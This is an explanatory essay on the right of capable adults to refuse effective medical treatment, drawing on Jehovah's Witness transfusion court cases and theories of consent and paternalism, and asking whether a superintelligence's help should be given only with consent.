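# Refusals of Effective Medical Treatment and Superintelligent Help Given Only by Consent

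## What opt-in-only help means and why medical refusals bear on it

Some people refuse medical treatment that would very probably help them. Many Jehovah's Witnesses refuse blood transfusions, some parents refuse vaccines for their children, and some Deaf people refuse cochlear implants. Judges and medical ethicists have had to decide when a doctor must accept such a refusal, including when the patient will die without the treatment. Their answers also bear on artificial intelligence (AI). If an AI could one day cure most diseases, some people would not want its cures, and its builders would have to decide whether it should help them anyway.

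An AI of that power would be a superintelligence. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) defines this as an intellect far better than the best human brains at practically everything, including scientific work, general wisdom and social skill. This excludes a chess computer, which is good at only one thing, and corporations and the scientific community, which are too loosely joined to count as one mind. Menezes (2016), in *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually*, quotes another of Bostrom's definitions, which uses humans in general as the comparison instead of the best human brains. Both definitions require broad ability.

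Nobody has built a superintelligence. Bostrom expected that one equipped with advanced nanotechnology could eliminate disease, poverty and "unnecessary suffering of all kinds", and he thought it would probably develop ways to end ageing and finely control human mood and motivation. These are one philosopher's forecasts, but they give an idea of how much help it might offer. Almost everyone would accept some of this help, though many people would want to think hard before accepting other parts, such as control over their motivation.

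### Three rules for giving help

Opt-in-only help is given to a person only after she agrees to it. It is easy to confuse with opt-out help, which she receives unless she has refused it. Imposed help is given regardless of what she has said.

Suppose an ambulance brings in a woman who is unconscious and bleeding heavily after a road accident. She will die without a transfusion, nobody can reach her family, and her wallet holds nothing about her wishes. Under a strict rule of opt-in-only help, the doctors may not transfuse her because she has not agreed and cannot agree now. Under opt-out help, they transfuse her at once. Then a nurse finds a signed card in her coat that refuses blood. This is an advance refusal, which a person records for a time when she cannot decide. Opt-out help now also forbids the transfusion, and the doctors would go ahead only under a rule of imposed help. If the card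 had instead recorded her agreement to any emergency treatment, all three rules would have let them proceed.

Emergency medicine gives the woman without a card something like opt-out help. The usual defence is presumed consent, the assumption that a patient who cannot answer would agree to treatment. Some ethicists call this a fiction, since nobody agrees to surgery merely by not carrying a card that refuses it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* offers a more modest reading, in which doctors claim only that she would have consented if she had been able to decide, because most people would and nothing suggests that she is unusual. This reading seems right, but it means doctors act on a guess about what she would agree to, without her actual agreement.

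Strict opt-in-only help rules out acting on a guess about what someone would want, however good the guess is. According to the same entry, patients will refuse treatments that reliable algorithms predict they would be glad to have had. Bostrom went further and suggested asking a superintelligence to estimate how people would judge an outcome after thinking about it for a very long time. Neither prediction would count as consent under the opt-in rule. Anyone who favours the rule must therefore either let the woman without a card die or make an exception for people who cannot answer.

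Whether help is opt-in-only or opt-out matters a good deal in practice, even for people who can answer and are free to decline either way. Those who never get round to deciding receive the help under an opt-out rule but not under an opt-in-only rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* reports that savings rates rise when employers enrol their staff in a pension plan automatically and let them leave. Under some policies, hospitals likewise take organs from the dead or test incoming patients for HIV unless the person has objected.

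### Who refuses, and what they refuse

Jehovah's Witnesses are a Christian denomination founded in nineteenth-century America that reports about 9.2 million members. Their ban on transfusions goes back some 75 years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Jehovah's Witnesses ease policy on transfusions* (2026). Boston 25 News' *Jehovah's Witnesses allow blood-derived products but keep ban on whole-blood transfusions* explains that the ban rests on a biblical command to "abstain" from blood, which Jewish and other Christian traditions have read as a rule about food. A transfusion replaces blood lost through surgery, accident or violence, and can save a patient's life. Since September 2026, according to Jehovah's Witnesses' *Each Witness Now Decides Whether to Accept or Donate Main Blood Components*, members may decide for themselves about red cells, white cells, plasma and platelets, but the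 ban on whole blood remains.

In Nigeria in late 2025, for example, a Jehovah's Witness with cancer, known publicly as Auntie Esther, declined a transfusion that her doctors recommended. Nigerians had donated more than 30 million naira for her treatment, enough to cover a plan that included blood. She chose a longer and more expensive plan without it, and died, according to Premium Times' *Jehovah's Witnesses permit personal blood use, uphold long-standing transfusion ban*, which drew on reports in another Nigerian paper, The Punch. The transfusion might not have saved her.

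People who refuse vaccines share no common creed. Some doubt that vaccines are safe, some distrust the officials and companies behind them, and others object on religious or moral grounds. Many are parents refusing on behalf of a child, which is called surrogate refusal. Doctors give vaccines to healthy people to prepare their immune systems for a disease before they encounter it. Vaccination often protects other people too, so refusing it is harder to regard as a private matter. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, mentions vaccine refusal in *Machines of Loving Grace* when he worries about people opting out of AI's benefits.

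A cochlear implant is an electronic device that stimulates the auditory nerve directly. It gives many deaf people access to sound, including speech, though it does not restore ordinary hearing. Some Deaf people decline it; the capital letter marks membership of a community with its own sign language and culture. A Jehovah's Witness can refuse a blood transfusion while agreeing that it would save her life, but many Deaf people who refuse implants dispute the more basic premise that deafness is a defect in need of treatment.

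Given that dispute, "effective treatment" here means treatment that good evidence shows to improve the outcome doctors use it for, whether or not the patient values that outcome. An implant that lets a woman hear speech is effective in this sense even if she has no wish to hear it.

### Consent, refusal and paternalism

Informed consent requires that the patient understands what the doctor has disclosed, agrees voluntarily and has decision-making capacity, which is the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision when it must be made. An informed refusal comes from someone who understands the treatment, the alternatives and the consequences of declining. A man gives one if he learns that surgeons could remove his tumour, hears what will happen if they do not, and still declines the operation. Voluntariness can be hard to judge, as in the case of Auntie Esther, whose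 church had reportedly warned her that she might be expelled if she accepted blood.

A doctor must respect an informed refusal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a substantial intervention on a capable adult without her consent is impermissible unless others are in severe danger. This holds even if the treatment would help her, her physicians recommend it, or she had agreed to it several times before changing her mind.

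The entry on consent discusses seven answers to the question of why one layperson should be able to veto what many experts recommend, and finds difficulties with all of them. The simplest is that consent protects patients from careless or overconfident doctors, and that patients usually know their own good best. But concern for a Jehovah's Witness's health can hardly be the reason for letting her refuse a transfusion she needs. Autonomy, a person's government of her own life by her own plan, explains her case better, and bioethicists have favoured it since the 1970s. It does less well with a capable man who refuses safe, urgent surgery because he has misunderstood a medical fact, when there is no time to correct him. His choice is uninformed and so not autonomous, yet doctors still may not operate on him by force, even to spare him a moderate disability.

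There are other explanations for why doctors need consent. Requiring it guards against assault and deceit, and maintains public trust in doctors. It may also be required because people own their bodies, because nobody should live under another's arbitrary control, or because the boundary of the body matters to a person's sense of integrity. Each explains part of the practice. But public trust, for instance, cannot explain why a doctor who violates consent in secret and is never found out has done wrong, and the worry about arbitrary control does little to explain why a closely supervised doctor must still ask.

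Much of this goes back to the harm principle, which the English philosopher John Stuart Mill put forward in *On Liberty* in 1859. It holds that society may compel a person against his will only to stop him from harming other people. His own good, physical or moral, is in Mill's words "not a sufficient warrant". Mill counted the pressure of public opinion as compulsion, as well as legal penalties. Under this principle, a health authority may isolate a woman with a dangerous contagious infection, but it may not force her to have chemotherapy for a cancer that threatens only her.

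Forcing the chemotherapy on her would be paternalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy analyses paternalism as interfering with someone's liberty or autonomy, without their consent, only because one believes it will do them good. "Without her consent" covers more than "against her will". The doctors who transfuse the unconscious woman who carries no card act without her consent, though it is doubtful that they interfere with her liberty.

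The American legal philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished soft from hard paternalism in *Harm to Self* (1986). Arneson (1998), in *Paternalism*, defines soft paternalism as the doctrine that interfering with people for their own good is justifiable only when they did not choose in a substantially voluntary way. Mill's example was a man about to step onto a damaged bridge. If nobody can warn him in a language he understands, a passer-by may hold him back to find out whether he knows about the damage, but must let him go if he knows and wants to cross. The medical counterpart is the man who misunderstood his surgery. Feinberg allowed the state to prevent self-harming conduct that is "substantially nonvoluntary", and some philosophers have defended forced care in cases rather like that of the surgery patient. In such cases, hospitals protect a refusal that a soft paternalist might override.

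Hard paternalism goes further and at least sometimes permits interfering with an informed, voluntary choice by a capable person. A doctor practises it if he transfuses a Jehovah's Witness who knows that she will die without blood and has freely refused it. Its defenders may also value autonomy. They can argue that death ends a patient's ability to choose, and that even Mill would not let people freely sell themselves into slavery, because doing so would end their freedom.

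Work on AI has begun to use the same ideas. *Beneficent Intelligence* (2023) classes it as unjustified paternalism when someone uses an AI system to replace a person's options with those he thinks best for her, though she was following her own well-informed and considered values. *Positive Alignment* (2026) raises but does not answer the question of when an AI might resist a user's stated preferences for the sake of her longer-term flourishing.

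### Two uses of the same cases

People who favour opt-in-only help can appeal to medicine as a precedent. The argument runs:

1. Doctors and courts honour a capable, informed adult's refusal of effective treatment, even when she will die without it.
2. They are right to do so.
3. The reasons that make them right apply just as strongly to help from a superintelligence.
4. So a superintelligence may help such a person only with her consent.

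Premise 1 is a claim about law and hospital practice, and premise 2 is a moral judgement on that practice. The meaning of premise 3 depends on which of the seven reasons someone has for accepting premise 2. Some reasons concern the patient, since it is her body and her life. Others concern the helper, since doctors make mistakes, have their own interests and need oversight. Someone who accepts premise 2 because of doctors' failings has to ask whether a superintelligence would share them.

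Refusals alone do not show that superintelligent help should be opt-in, since opt-out help would honour every refusal too. The argument also depends on the wider medical practice of asking first. That practice is strict for surgery and much looser for a routine blood test, where a patient can consent by silently holding out her arm. The argument covers only capable adults. American law, for example, requires transfusions for minors even where their religion forbids them.

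Critics of consent rules can use the same cases. Former Witnesses have long said that the teaching on blood causes deaths that treatment would have prevented; one of them, Mitch Melin, spoke to the Los Angeles Times of "senseless loss of life". When the patient was a capable adult, the rule of consent allowed that death. Critics can therefore read the medical record as a measure of the suffering that remains because people refuse help that could prevent it. They can add that this suffering would grow with the power of the helper. Someone who turned down the machine that Bostrom described might forgo the end of disease and ageing, rather than the single treatment that a patient forgoes by refusing blood. None of this commits critics to transfusing Witnesses by force. They can accept the first two premises and deny the third, or they can deny the second and hold that doctors have been wrong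 to stand back.

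## The right of a capable adult to refuse life-saving treatment

The rule that doctors must not treat a capable patient who refuses grew out of a rule about surgery. In the 1914 New York case *Schloendorff v. Society of New York Hospital*, Justice Cardozo wrote that every adult of sound mind has "a right to determine what shall be done with his own body". He added that a surgeon who operates without consent commits an assault and must pay damages. The Ontario Court of Appeal quoted this in *Malette v. Shulman* (1990) as the classic statement of the right. But in that passage Cardozo did not mention patients who will die without the operation, and later courts had to decide whether the right covers them.

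Bernice Brooks, a Jehovah's Witness in Illinois, had made clear that she would not accept blood. According to Bioethics Today's *The End of an Absolute* (2026), a court appointed a conservator to consent on her behalf, and doctors then gave her a transfusion. The Illinois Supreme Court reversed the authorisation in 1965. A conservator makes sense for a patient who cannot decide, but Brooks had already decided, and the conservator's consent replaced her refusal. The ruling became an important precedent for the principle that doctors may not override a competent adult's religious refusal just because they believe treatment would save her. American courts have handled children's cases differently, relying on the US Supreme Court's 1944 ruling in *Prince v. Massachusetts*.

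### An unconscious patient with a refusal card

Georgette Malette's case closely resembles the earlier example of the woman who arrives at hospital unconscious with a refusal card in her coat. On 30 June 1979, Malette's husband was driving her through northern Ontario when their car hit a truck. The crash killed him and left her unconscious, with severe head and face injuries. David Shulman, the family doctor on emergency duty at the hospital in Kirkland Lake, ordered fluids to keep up her blood volume. A nurse then found a card in her purse. Malette had signed it, but it was undated and unwitnessed. In it she refused blood under any circumstances, declared that she fully realised what this implied, and listed the substitutes she would accept, including one of the fluids Shulman had ordered.

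Malette kept bleeding and her blood pressure dropped. Shulman knew about the card, but he decided that she needed blood to survive, and he gave her the transfusions himself. About three hours later her daughter arrived, told him that Malette would not want blood, and signed a document forbidding it, but Shulman continued the transfusions. Malette made a very good recovery and sued him.

The trial judge found nothing wrong with Shulman's medical care and thought it might well have saved her life. The judge still ordered Shulman to pay her $20,000 for battery, the civil wrong of touching someone harmfully or offensively without consent. The Court of Appeal upheld the award in 1990.

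Shulman accepted that a conscious patient may refuse any treatment, even if her doctor thinks the refusal unwise. But he argued that a card was not enough, because a patient who refuses necessary treatment should first hear from a doctor what will happen to her, and he had never had the chance to tell Malette. Without an informed refusal, he said, he had to treat her like any other emergency patient. Justice Robins, who wrote the appeal judgment, replied that Malette had written her instructions precisely for situations in which no doctor could advise her, so the lack of advice could not cancel them. He compared her to a patient who tells her doctor "no blood" and then passes out. The doctor would still have to obey that patient, and Robins saw no reason to treat the card differently.

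Shulman also doubted whether the card expressed Malette's wishes. He thought she might have left her religion since signing it, signed it to please her family, or changed her mind on learning that she was about to die. The Ontario Court of Appeal regarded these doubts as speculation. Shulman could have gone ahead if he had had evidence that the card did not express her wishes, but he had none, and she was still carrying it.

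Finally, he worried that if a doctor obeyed the card and the patient died, her family might sue him, claiming that she would have accepted blood at the end. Robins answered that such a claim must fail because people who choose to carry these cards accept the consequences, and neither they nor their dependants can later claim that the card did not reflect the carrier's wishes.

### Presumed consent and its limits

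Without the card, Shulman could lawfully have transfused Malette. In an emergency, a doctor may treat a patient who cannot decide, without consent, if nobody with legal authority to decide for her is available and waiting would put her at risk of death or serious injury. The treatment must also be one that a reasonable person would agree to and that the patient herself would probably agree to.

Lawyers have explained this rule in two ways. One is that the patient gives implied consent, a fiction that some ethicists complain about. The other, which Robins preferred, is that necessity excuses the doctor even though the patient has not agreed to anything. On either account, he thought, the law sets consent aside on the assumption that the patient would want the help if she could speak.

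Shulman could not make that assumption about Malette, because he knew from her card that she would not want the help. Emergency treatment of unconscious people in Ontario is therefore opt-out help, and carrying a card is a way to opt out.

### The interests of the state

Shulman argued that the state's interests in preserving life and in protecting the integrity of the medical profession should override even a genuine refusal. Courts take both interests seriously. Robins agreed that the state may sometimes require people to undergo medical procedures to remove a health threat to the community, and that it may ban some activities because they are inherently dangerous to participants.

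But Robins did not think the interest in preserving life could justify forcing a blood transfusion on Malette. No law stopped a patient from declining necessary treatment or a doctor from honouring her decision. Doctors were liable for treating people without consent, even when the treatment helped, and he took this as a sign that the law already favoured individual choice. He admitted that standing by is hard for doctors, who have dedicated themselves to saving lives. Yet if a doctor's conscience could override a patient's decision, the patient would have a right to decide only when the doctor agreed with her.

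Two other interests, in preventing suicide and in protecting innocent third parties, did not apply to Malette. She wanted to recover and refused one means of doing so, and her refusal put no one else in danger. A parent of young children might present a harder case, because the children would lose the person who looks after them, but Robins did not have to decide how much their need should count.

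The European Court of Human Rights gave more weight to the interest in protecting other people in *C.P. v. Spain* (2026). C.P. was more than 42 weeks pregnant and wanted to give birth at home with a midwife. Doctors could not confirm from a heart tracing that the baby was well, and feared the baby might run short of oxygen or die. A Spanish judge ordered C.P. into hospital without hearing from her, and police spent more than an hour at her door persuading her and her partner to comply. Labour began on its own the next day, and doctors later delivered a healthy daughter by caesarean section with C.P.'s consent.

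The European Court found no violation of C.P.'s rights. Judge Kateřina Šimáčková dissented, calling the conflict between mother and child artificial. She thought the Spanish judge could have sent a medical team to the house, or at least listened to C.P. first. Her criticism of the procedure is persuasive, since even a short telephone call might have shown whether C.P. would accept some other safeguard. But the Spanish judge had made the order to protect the baby, so the case gives little support for forcing treatment on a patient for her own sake.

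### Why Pindo Mulla won

Rosa Pindo Mulla, a Jehovah's Witness living in Soria, Spain, did nearly everything a patient could to make her refusal of blood known. The European Court of Human Rights' *Pindo Mulla v. Spain* (2024) records that she wrote an advance refusal in 2017, after doctors advised surgery for a growth in her womb. She signed it before three witnesses, registered it officially and named two friends to speak for her. In June 2018 she went into hospital there with bleeding, refused a transfusion again and signed the hospital's form. By the next morning her haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, had fallen by more than 60 per cent in two days. A blood specialist warned her that her life might be in danger, and she refused again.

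Her doctors sent her by ambulance to La Paz, a hospital in Madrid known for treating patients without blood. While she was on the way, three anaesthetists at La Paz faxed a duty judge to ask what they should do. They left out her name and wrote that she had verbally refused "all types of treatment", but she had refused only blood, and in writing. An hour later the judge authorised whatever treatment would save her life.

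Pindo Mulla arrived conscious, with the highest score on a standard test of alertness. Nobody told her about the judge's order. She expected doctors to block the arteries feeding the growth, but surgeons removed her womb and gave her three transfusions of red cells. She learned the next day what had happened.

According to Strasbourg Observers (2024), she went to court mainly for a declaration that the authorities had violated her autonomy, which she hoped would protect future patients. The Spanish appeal judges insisted on a written refusal, but their copy of the hospital form lacked her signature, and nobody has explained why. They also set aside her advance refusal because it applied only if she could not express her wishes, and they believed that she could. This reasoning is hard to accept, because if she was able to decide when she reached La Paz, the doctors there should have asked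 her.

The case went to the Grand Chamber, a panel of 17 judges that hears the European Court's most important cases. The judges affirmed that a capable adult may refuse treatment even when the result will be fatal. But this right is part of the broader right to respect for private life, which states may limit, and in an emergency the state also has a duty to protect life. The judges therefore required that the patient refuse freely, be able to decide and understand the consequences. Her refusal must also be clear, apply to the situation and reflect her current position. If doctors have reasonable grounds to doubt any of this, they must make reasonable efforts to find out what she wants. If the doubt remains, they should save her life.

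The European Court of Human Rights ruled against Spain because the authorities had made too little effort in reaching the decision. The duty judge did not know about Pindo Mulla's written refusals, and nobody had properly examined whether she could still decide for herself. The judge's order effectively gave the decision to the doctors without her knowledge. The court did not question that the doctors had saved her life. The Spanish government argued that being alive was compensation enough, but the court awarded her €12,000.

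### Why Lindholm lost

Seven weeks later the European Court of Human Rights also decided *Lindholm and the Estate after Leif Lindholm v. Denmark* (2024). Leif Lindholm, a 67-year-old Danish Jehovah's Witness, fell about two metres through a roof in September 2014 while taking medicine that made him more likely to bleed. He was awake but disoriented when he reached hospital, and lost consciousness the next day. He was carrying an advance refusal of blood, signed in 2012. In 2010, while conscious, he had refused a transfusion for a serious internal bleed against medical advice. His wife and children repeatedly told the staff that he would not want one now.

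For two days the doctors tried to treat him without blood, using drugs to reduce the bleeding and help his body make new blood cells. His haemoglobin still fell to about a third of its earlier level, and pressure was building in his brain. The chief physician then gave him one bag of blood. Lindholm died a month later, from a cause unrelated to the transfusion.

Under Danish law, a refusal of blood binds doctors only if the patient gives it during the current illness, after a health professional has explained the consequences. Doctors must take an earlier refusal into account, but they may override it to save an unconscious patient. Lindholm was never lucid enough in hospital to repeat his earlier refusal.

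Two of the three judges on Denmark's High Court sided with his family. They found no reasonable doubt about what he wanted, and the chief physician had testified that he never doubted the family's account but had to follow the rules. The majority also noted that, under a strict reading of the law, a person who arrived at the hospital unconscious could never refuse blood, however well he had documented his wishes.

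The Danish Supreme Court unanimously reversed their decision. It said that parliament had wanted to prevent the death of an unconscious patient who would have agreed to treatment when the time came. When the rule first came before parliament in 1998, the health minister had warned that doctors would struggle to tell from a document what a patient really wanted, and that a new treatment might have appeared since he signed it. The European Court of Human Rights unanimously accepted this reasoning, because each state may choose whether to make advance refusals binding. It acknowledged that the rule might affect Witnesses more than other people, but held that the aim of protecting health justified this.

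National law explains much of the difference between the two results. Spain had chosen to make advance refusals binding and then failed to make its system work, whereas Denmark had chosen not to make them binding in cases like Lindholm's. But Pindo Mulla would probably have met the Danish conditions too, since she refused during her illness and after a specialist's warning. Lindholm lacked only a few lucid minutes in hospital in which to do the same. He would probably have won in Ontario, where Malette succeeded with an undated card and far less evidence behind it.

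Any rule on advance refusals will sometimes lead doctors to force treatment on people who meant what they wrote, or to let people die who would have changed their minds. The Spanish government told the European Court that some patients at La Paz do change their minds when they realise that they may die, though it is hard to know how common this is. Denmark accepts more forced treatment to prevent deaths of this kind, and Ontario does the opposite.

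The Danish rule spares doctors from having to judge in an emergency whether a written refusal is sincere. That advantage does little to justify what happened to Lindholm, whose doctors had three days, a cooperative family and no real doubt that he meant his refusal. Ontario's approach seems better in a case like his, since he had knowingly accepted the risk that doctors might follow his card after his beliefs had changed.

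The Witnesses' change of teaching in September 2026 makes that risk more serious, however. Lindholm and Pindo Mulla had both refused by name the blood components that members may now accept. Some people will still be carrying cards that they signed under the old teaching and would not sign now. An Ontario doctor needs evidence before setting a card aside, and it is unclear whether the new teaching would be enough, since a patient who was free to change her mind may not have done so.

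### Refusing treatment and demanding it

Pindo Mulla won her case, but this did not give her a right to the operation she had been expecting. She argued before the European Court of Human Rights that surgery had not been so urgent and that the doctors had alternatives, but the judges declined to second-guess the medical decisions. Unlike a patient who refuses treatment, one who demands it is asking a doctor to do something, perhaps something he thinks will harm her.

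Many Jehovah's Witnesses want surgery but refuse blood. Danish law treats the request for surgery and the refusal of blood separately. If the operation can wait, a surgeon who thinks it wrong to operate without blood may decline, but must refer the patient to a colleague. A surgeon who agrees to operate must not transfuse her, even if she starts bleeding to death. In urgent cases the surgeon cannot decline and must give her the best care possible without blood.

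The same distinction separates refusing treatment from asking for help to die. Either may end in the patient's death, but only the second requires the doctor to help bring it about. The French government, which intervened in Pindo Mulla's case, pointed out that the European Court lets each state decide whether to permit assisted suicide. The Court gives states much less freedom to force treatment. It has held since 2002 that imposing treatment on a capable adult interferes with her physical integrity, even if she may die without it.

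### Why the right exists

Malette won her case because the law of battery protects people's bodies from unwanted contact. Bodily integrity also explains why a patient can refuse treatment but not demand it, since a doctor who declines to operate leaves the patient's body as it was. It also fits the trial judge's view that the right to refuse does not depend on understanding the risks, since people do not normally have to show that they understand the consequences before telling others not to touch them. The European and Danish judges were less willing to separate the right from understanding, at least when the patient's life was at stake.

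The obvious objection is that a transfusion is a tiny intrusion, made through a needle, compared with the death it may prevent. Shulman's lawyer argued similarly that the battery was merely technical and deserved only nominal damages. The Ontario Court of Appeal found some merit in this but upheld the award because Malette had suffered mentally and emotionally. Pindo Mulla compared her own transfusions to rape, and for a patient who experiences them that way, a small needle doesn't make the intrusion minor. This is a good reply, but it relies on what blood means to her, and therefore on her values as well as her body.

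Robins appealed to those values directly. He wrote that transfusing a Witness against her instructions would show disrespect for the religious values by which she has chosen to live. Here the right protects self-government, and the most serious objection is the hard paternalist's point that a woman can't govern herself if she is dead. By transfusing Malette, Shulman overrode one of her decisions but enabled her to make many more. Robins replied that free choice is itself one of the "fundamental constituents of life", so denying it makes life less valuable. A critic can agree with this and still think that the loss of one choice is justified by years of later ones.

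The trial judge gave a better answer, which was that people have long honoured those who hold some things dearer than their own lives, such as soldiers, police officers, religious martyrs and parents who die protecting a child. People don't say that such a parent should have saved herself so that she could make more decisions later. Governing one's own life includes deciding what to risk it for. The critic may say that the parent saves somebody, whereas Malette's death would have saved nobody. That is a reason to doubt the value of what Malette was willing to die for, but self-government would mean little if people could exercise it only for purposes that others found worthwhile.

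Another common argument is that each person is the best judge of her own good. This works well for many medical decisions. Whether a knee operation is worth six weeks on crutches depends largely on how much the patient minds the pain and the crutches, and she knows that better than her surgeon does. But a Jehovah's Witness who refuses blood does so because she believes she would lose resurrection and eternal life by accepting it. Refusing is clearly in her interest if that belief is true, but she may die for a mistake, and her sincerity doesn't make her a good judge of whether it is true.

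Defenders can reply that the doctor is no better a judge, because he knows more than she does about blood loss but not about resurrection. That is true, and it gives him a reason for modesty, but it hardly shows that she judges well. The Ontario judges did not need to show that she did. They held that a capable adult's decision stands however foolish it looks to others, and that a doctor may not pass judgment on the religious principles behind it. The right they upheld therefore cannot depend on patients knowing what is good for them.

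## When a refusal counts as the person's own

The Ontario judges needed to know that Malette's decision was her own, but they did not ask whether it was wise. A doctor who follows a patient's refusal may not be deferring to her if she was delirious, was trying to please her mother, or had been told something false about her options. Doctors and courts therefore check that a patient who refuses treatment, like one who consents to it, is capable of deciding, informed, and free from pressure.

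### Capacity

The psychologist Thomas Grisso and the psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum divided decision-making capacity into four abilities. A patient must be able to express a choice, understand what the doctor tells her, appreciate that it applies to her, and reason about her options in light of what she wants. Suppose a doctor tells a woman that her appendix is about to burst. If she changes her answer every few minutes, she has not expressed a choice. If she cannot say what the operation is for, she has not understood. If she explains it correctly but insists that the scan belongs to another patient, she does not appreciate her situation. And if she accepts all of it and says that she wants above all to live, but refuses because of the day of the week, she is not reasoning from what she wants.

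Prejudice, like illness, can interfere with appreciation. *When do nudges undermine voluntary consent?* gives an example from real clinical practice. A patient called Betty has early cervical cancer that surgery would almost certainly cure. She refuses it because she feels well and thinks that people with cancer look and feel sick. She also distrusts her doctor because he is black. Betty could probably repeat the diagnosis word for word, but she does not believe it is true of her.

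In England and Wales she would probably keep her right to refuse. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, a person lacks capacity only if an impairment or disturbance of her mind or brain leaves her unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate a decision. Racism is not usually such an impairment or disturbance. Doctors must also presume that an adult has capacity, help her to decide if they can, and not conclude that she lacks capacity merely because her decision is unwise. The same rules protect Jehovah's Witnesses who refuse blood, because holding a religious belief is not a brain disorder, even if a doctor finds the belief absurd.

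A refusal can be the person's own even if they have a serious mental disorder, as the High Court in London showed in *Re C* (1994). C was a 68-year-old man with paranoid schizophrenia who lived in Broadmoor, a high-security psychiatric hospital. He falsely believed that he had been a great doctor and had never lost a patient. When he developed gangrene in his foot, a surgeon put his chance of surviving without an amputation at about 15 per cent. C said he would rather die with two feet than live with one. He agreed to a smaller operation, and the immediate danger passed. But the hospital would not rule out amputating in future, so he asked the court to forbid it without his written consent.

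Justice Thorpe asked whether C could take in and retain the information about his treatment, believe it, and weigh it to reach a choice. He found that C could, and granted the order. C's delusions were about his career, and nobody had shown that they were the reason he wanted to keep his foot. Grisso and Appelbaum's research in the 1990s also counts against judging capacity from a diagnosis. Nearly half of the hospital patients with schizophrenia they studied performed adequately on all their measures of decision-making.

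The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock argued in *Deciding for Others* (1989) that the standard for judging whether a patient has the capacity to decide should rise with the risk of what the patient has chosen. Suppose a man with pneumonia is slightly confused by fever, and antibiotics would almost certainly cure him and do him little harm. If he agrees to take them, his doctor needs little proof that he has thought carefully, but if he refuses and may die, the doctor should ask for much more. The same man could then have the capacity to accept antibiotics but not to refuse them.

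Critics object that setting a harder test for riskier choices lets doctors override choices they dislike. Because doctors estimate the risk, patients who disagree with them face a harder test than patients who agree. A Jehovah's Witness who refuses blood while bleeding heavily will always face the hardest test. The ethicist Mark Wicclair added that a dangerous decision is not necessarily difficult. The man with pneumonia has to understand the same facts about antibiotics whether he accepts or refuses them.

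Buchanan and Brock accepted that their standard treats consent and refusal differently. They thought a capacity test had to balance respect for the patient's choice against protection from harm, and should give protection more weight when the harm is greater. A less troubling way to account for risk is to require the same abilities for either answer, but have the doctor check them more carefully when a mistake could be fatal. A doctor might spend two minutes assessing a patient who accepts antibiotics and bring in a psychiatrist for one who refuses them. The European Court took a similar approach in Pindo Mulla's case. A stubborn doctor could still keep finding doubts, so someone else should settle a serious dispute, as a judge did for C.

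### Information

Ethicists disagree about how much a patient has to take in. *Misaligned hope and conviction in health care* describes what it calls a thin view, on which she only needs to understand certain separate facts, such as that the operation requires a general anaesthetic, or how likely it is to succeed. Betty might meet that standard. *Premature consent and patient duties* discusses the work of Davis, who distinguishes a patient who has been informed, because a doctor told her something and she understood it, from one who is informed, because she also believes it. Thorpe's test in *Re C* included belief, though the 2005 Act does not list it separately.

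Requiring patients to believe everything doctors tell them would go too far, since doctors can explain facts but cannot make anyone accept them. *Premature consent and patient duties* suggests that doctors fulfil their duty of disclosure once the patient understands, but that they must try to correct disbelief in a few especially important facts. A cancer diagnosis is surely one of these. Whether God forbids transfusions is also important to a Witness's decision, but her surgeon cannot settle that question with medical evidence.

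But some errors behind refusals of blood are medical. Heather Winchester, a 75-year-old Witness in New South Wales, bled to death in September 2019 after an elective hysterectomy. *Coroner condemns Jehovah's Witness blood transfusion rules after follower's hospital death* (Wakatama, 2025) reports that she and her doctors had discussed worksheets on blood products that her church gave to members. The sheets listed artificial and animal haemoglobin as acceptable substitutes, but no hospital in the state had either. Church officials told the inquest that the church was a religious organisation and did not give members medical information. The coroner, David O'Neil, found the sheets inappropriate and recommended that Witnesses stop using them.

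O'Neil thought a transfusion could have saved Winchester. If Winchester had known that there was no substitute, she might still have refused a transfusion, but she might also have put off the operation or decided against it. An informed refusal requires knowing the alternatives, and the sheets could mislead people about those alternatives even if their religious convictions were entirely settled.

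PSNet (2004), an American website on patient safety, describes a more difficult case. A woman of about 30 was bleeding internally after a car accident and would die very soon without one or two units of blood. She refused them on religious grounds and said she understood the consequences. The emergency staff judged her competent and were ready to comply. Then her parents arrived and objected that she had converted only weeks earlier and so could not fully understand why her new religion forbade transfusions.

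She clearly understood the medical facts, and few believers of any religion could fully explain its doctrines. If hospitals tested patients on theology, they would override refusals from everyone but the learned. It would be better to treat her recent conversion as a reason to ask her, without her parents or minister present, how settled she is. With so little time, that might have to be one short conversation.

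### Pressure from a mother

The English Court of Appeal set aside a refusal of blood in *Re T* (1992). T was 20 years old and 34 weeks pregnant when she went into hospital after a car accident. Her mother was a Jehovah's Witness, but her father was not and T had never joined. After time alone with her mother, T told a nurse she did not want a transfusion. When she asked about a substitute, staff told her that there was one and that she would probably not need blood anyway. She then signed a refusal form that nobody had explained to her. Her baby was stillborn and she became critically ill. While she was unconscious on a ventilator, her father and her boyfriend asked a court to let the doctors transfuse her.

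The judges agreed that the doctors could treat T despite her refusal. They held that her mother had influenced her so strongly that the decision was not really her own. Lord Donaldson, who gave the leading judgment, did not object to relatives advising or arguing, even forcefully. He asked whether a patient means what she says or is only saying it "for a quiet life", to satisfy someone else, or because persuasion has left her unable to think for herself. He thought that a patient who is tired, in pain or on drugs is less able to resist, and that a parent or spouse can be especially hard to resist.

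C, who had delusions, kept his foot against medical advice, while a court overrode the refusal of T, a young woman with no mental disorder. One difference is that C had a reason of his own and held to it for weeks, whereas T announced her refusal suddenly, on the basis of a religion she did not practise. Besides her mother's influence, the judges' grounds were that T was weak and had taken strong painkillers, that the staff had falsely reassured her, and that she had not clearly meant her refusal to apply if her life were in danger. It is hard to say whether her mother's influence alone would have been enough.

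### Pressure from a congregation

Most adult Witnesses who refuse blood have believed the religion's teaching for years, so *Re T* does not help much in judging their refusals. Critics of the Witnesses point to a different kind of pressure. According to *Challenges in the care of Ewing's sarcoma in a Jehovah's Witness patient*, since 1961 the organisation has expelled members who deliberately accepted a forbidden component of blood and did not repent, and has told other members to avoid them. An expelled Witness can lose nearly all her friends and relatives. *Are there morally relevant differences between hymen restoration and bloodless treatment* suggests that it is to some extent understandable if a person would rather go without a life-saving operation than live like that.

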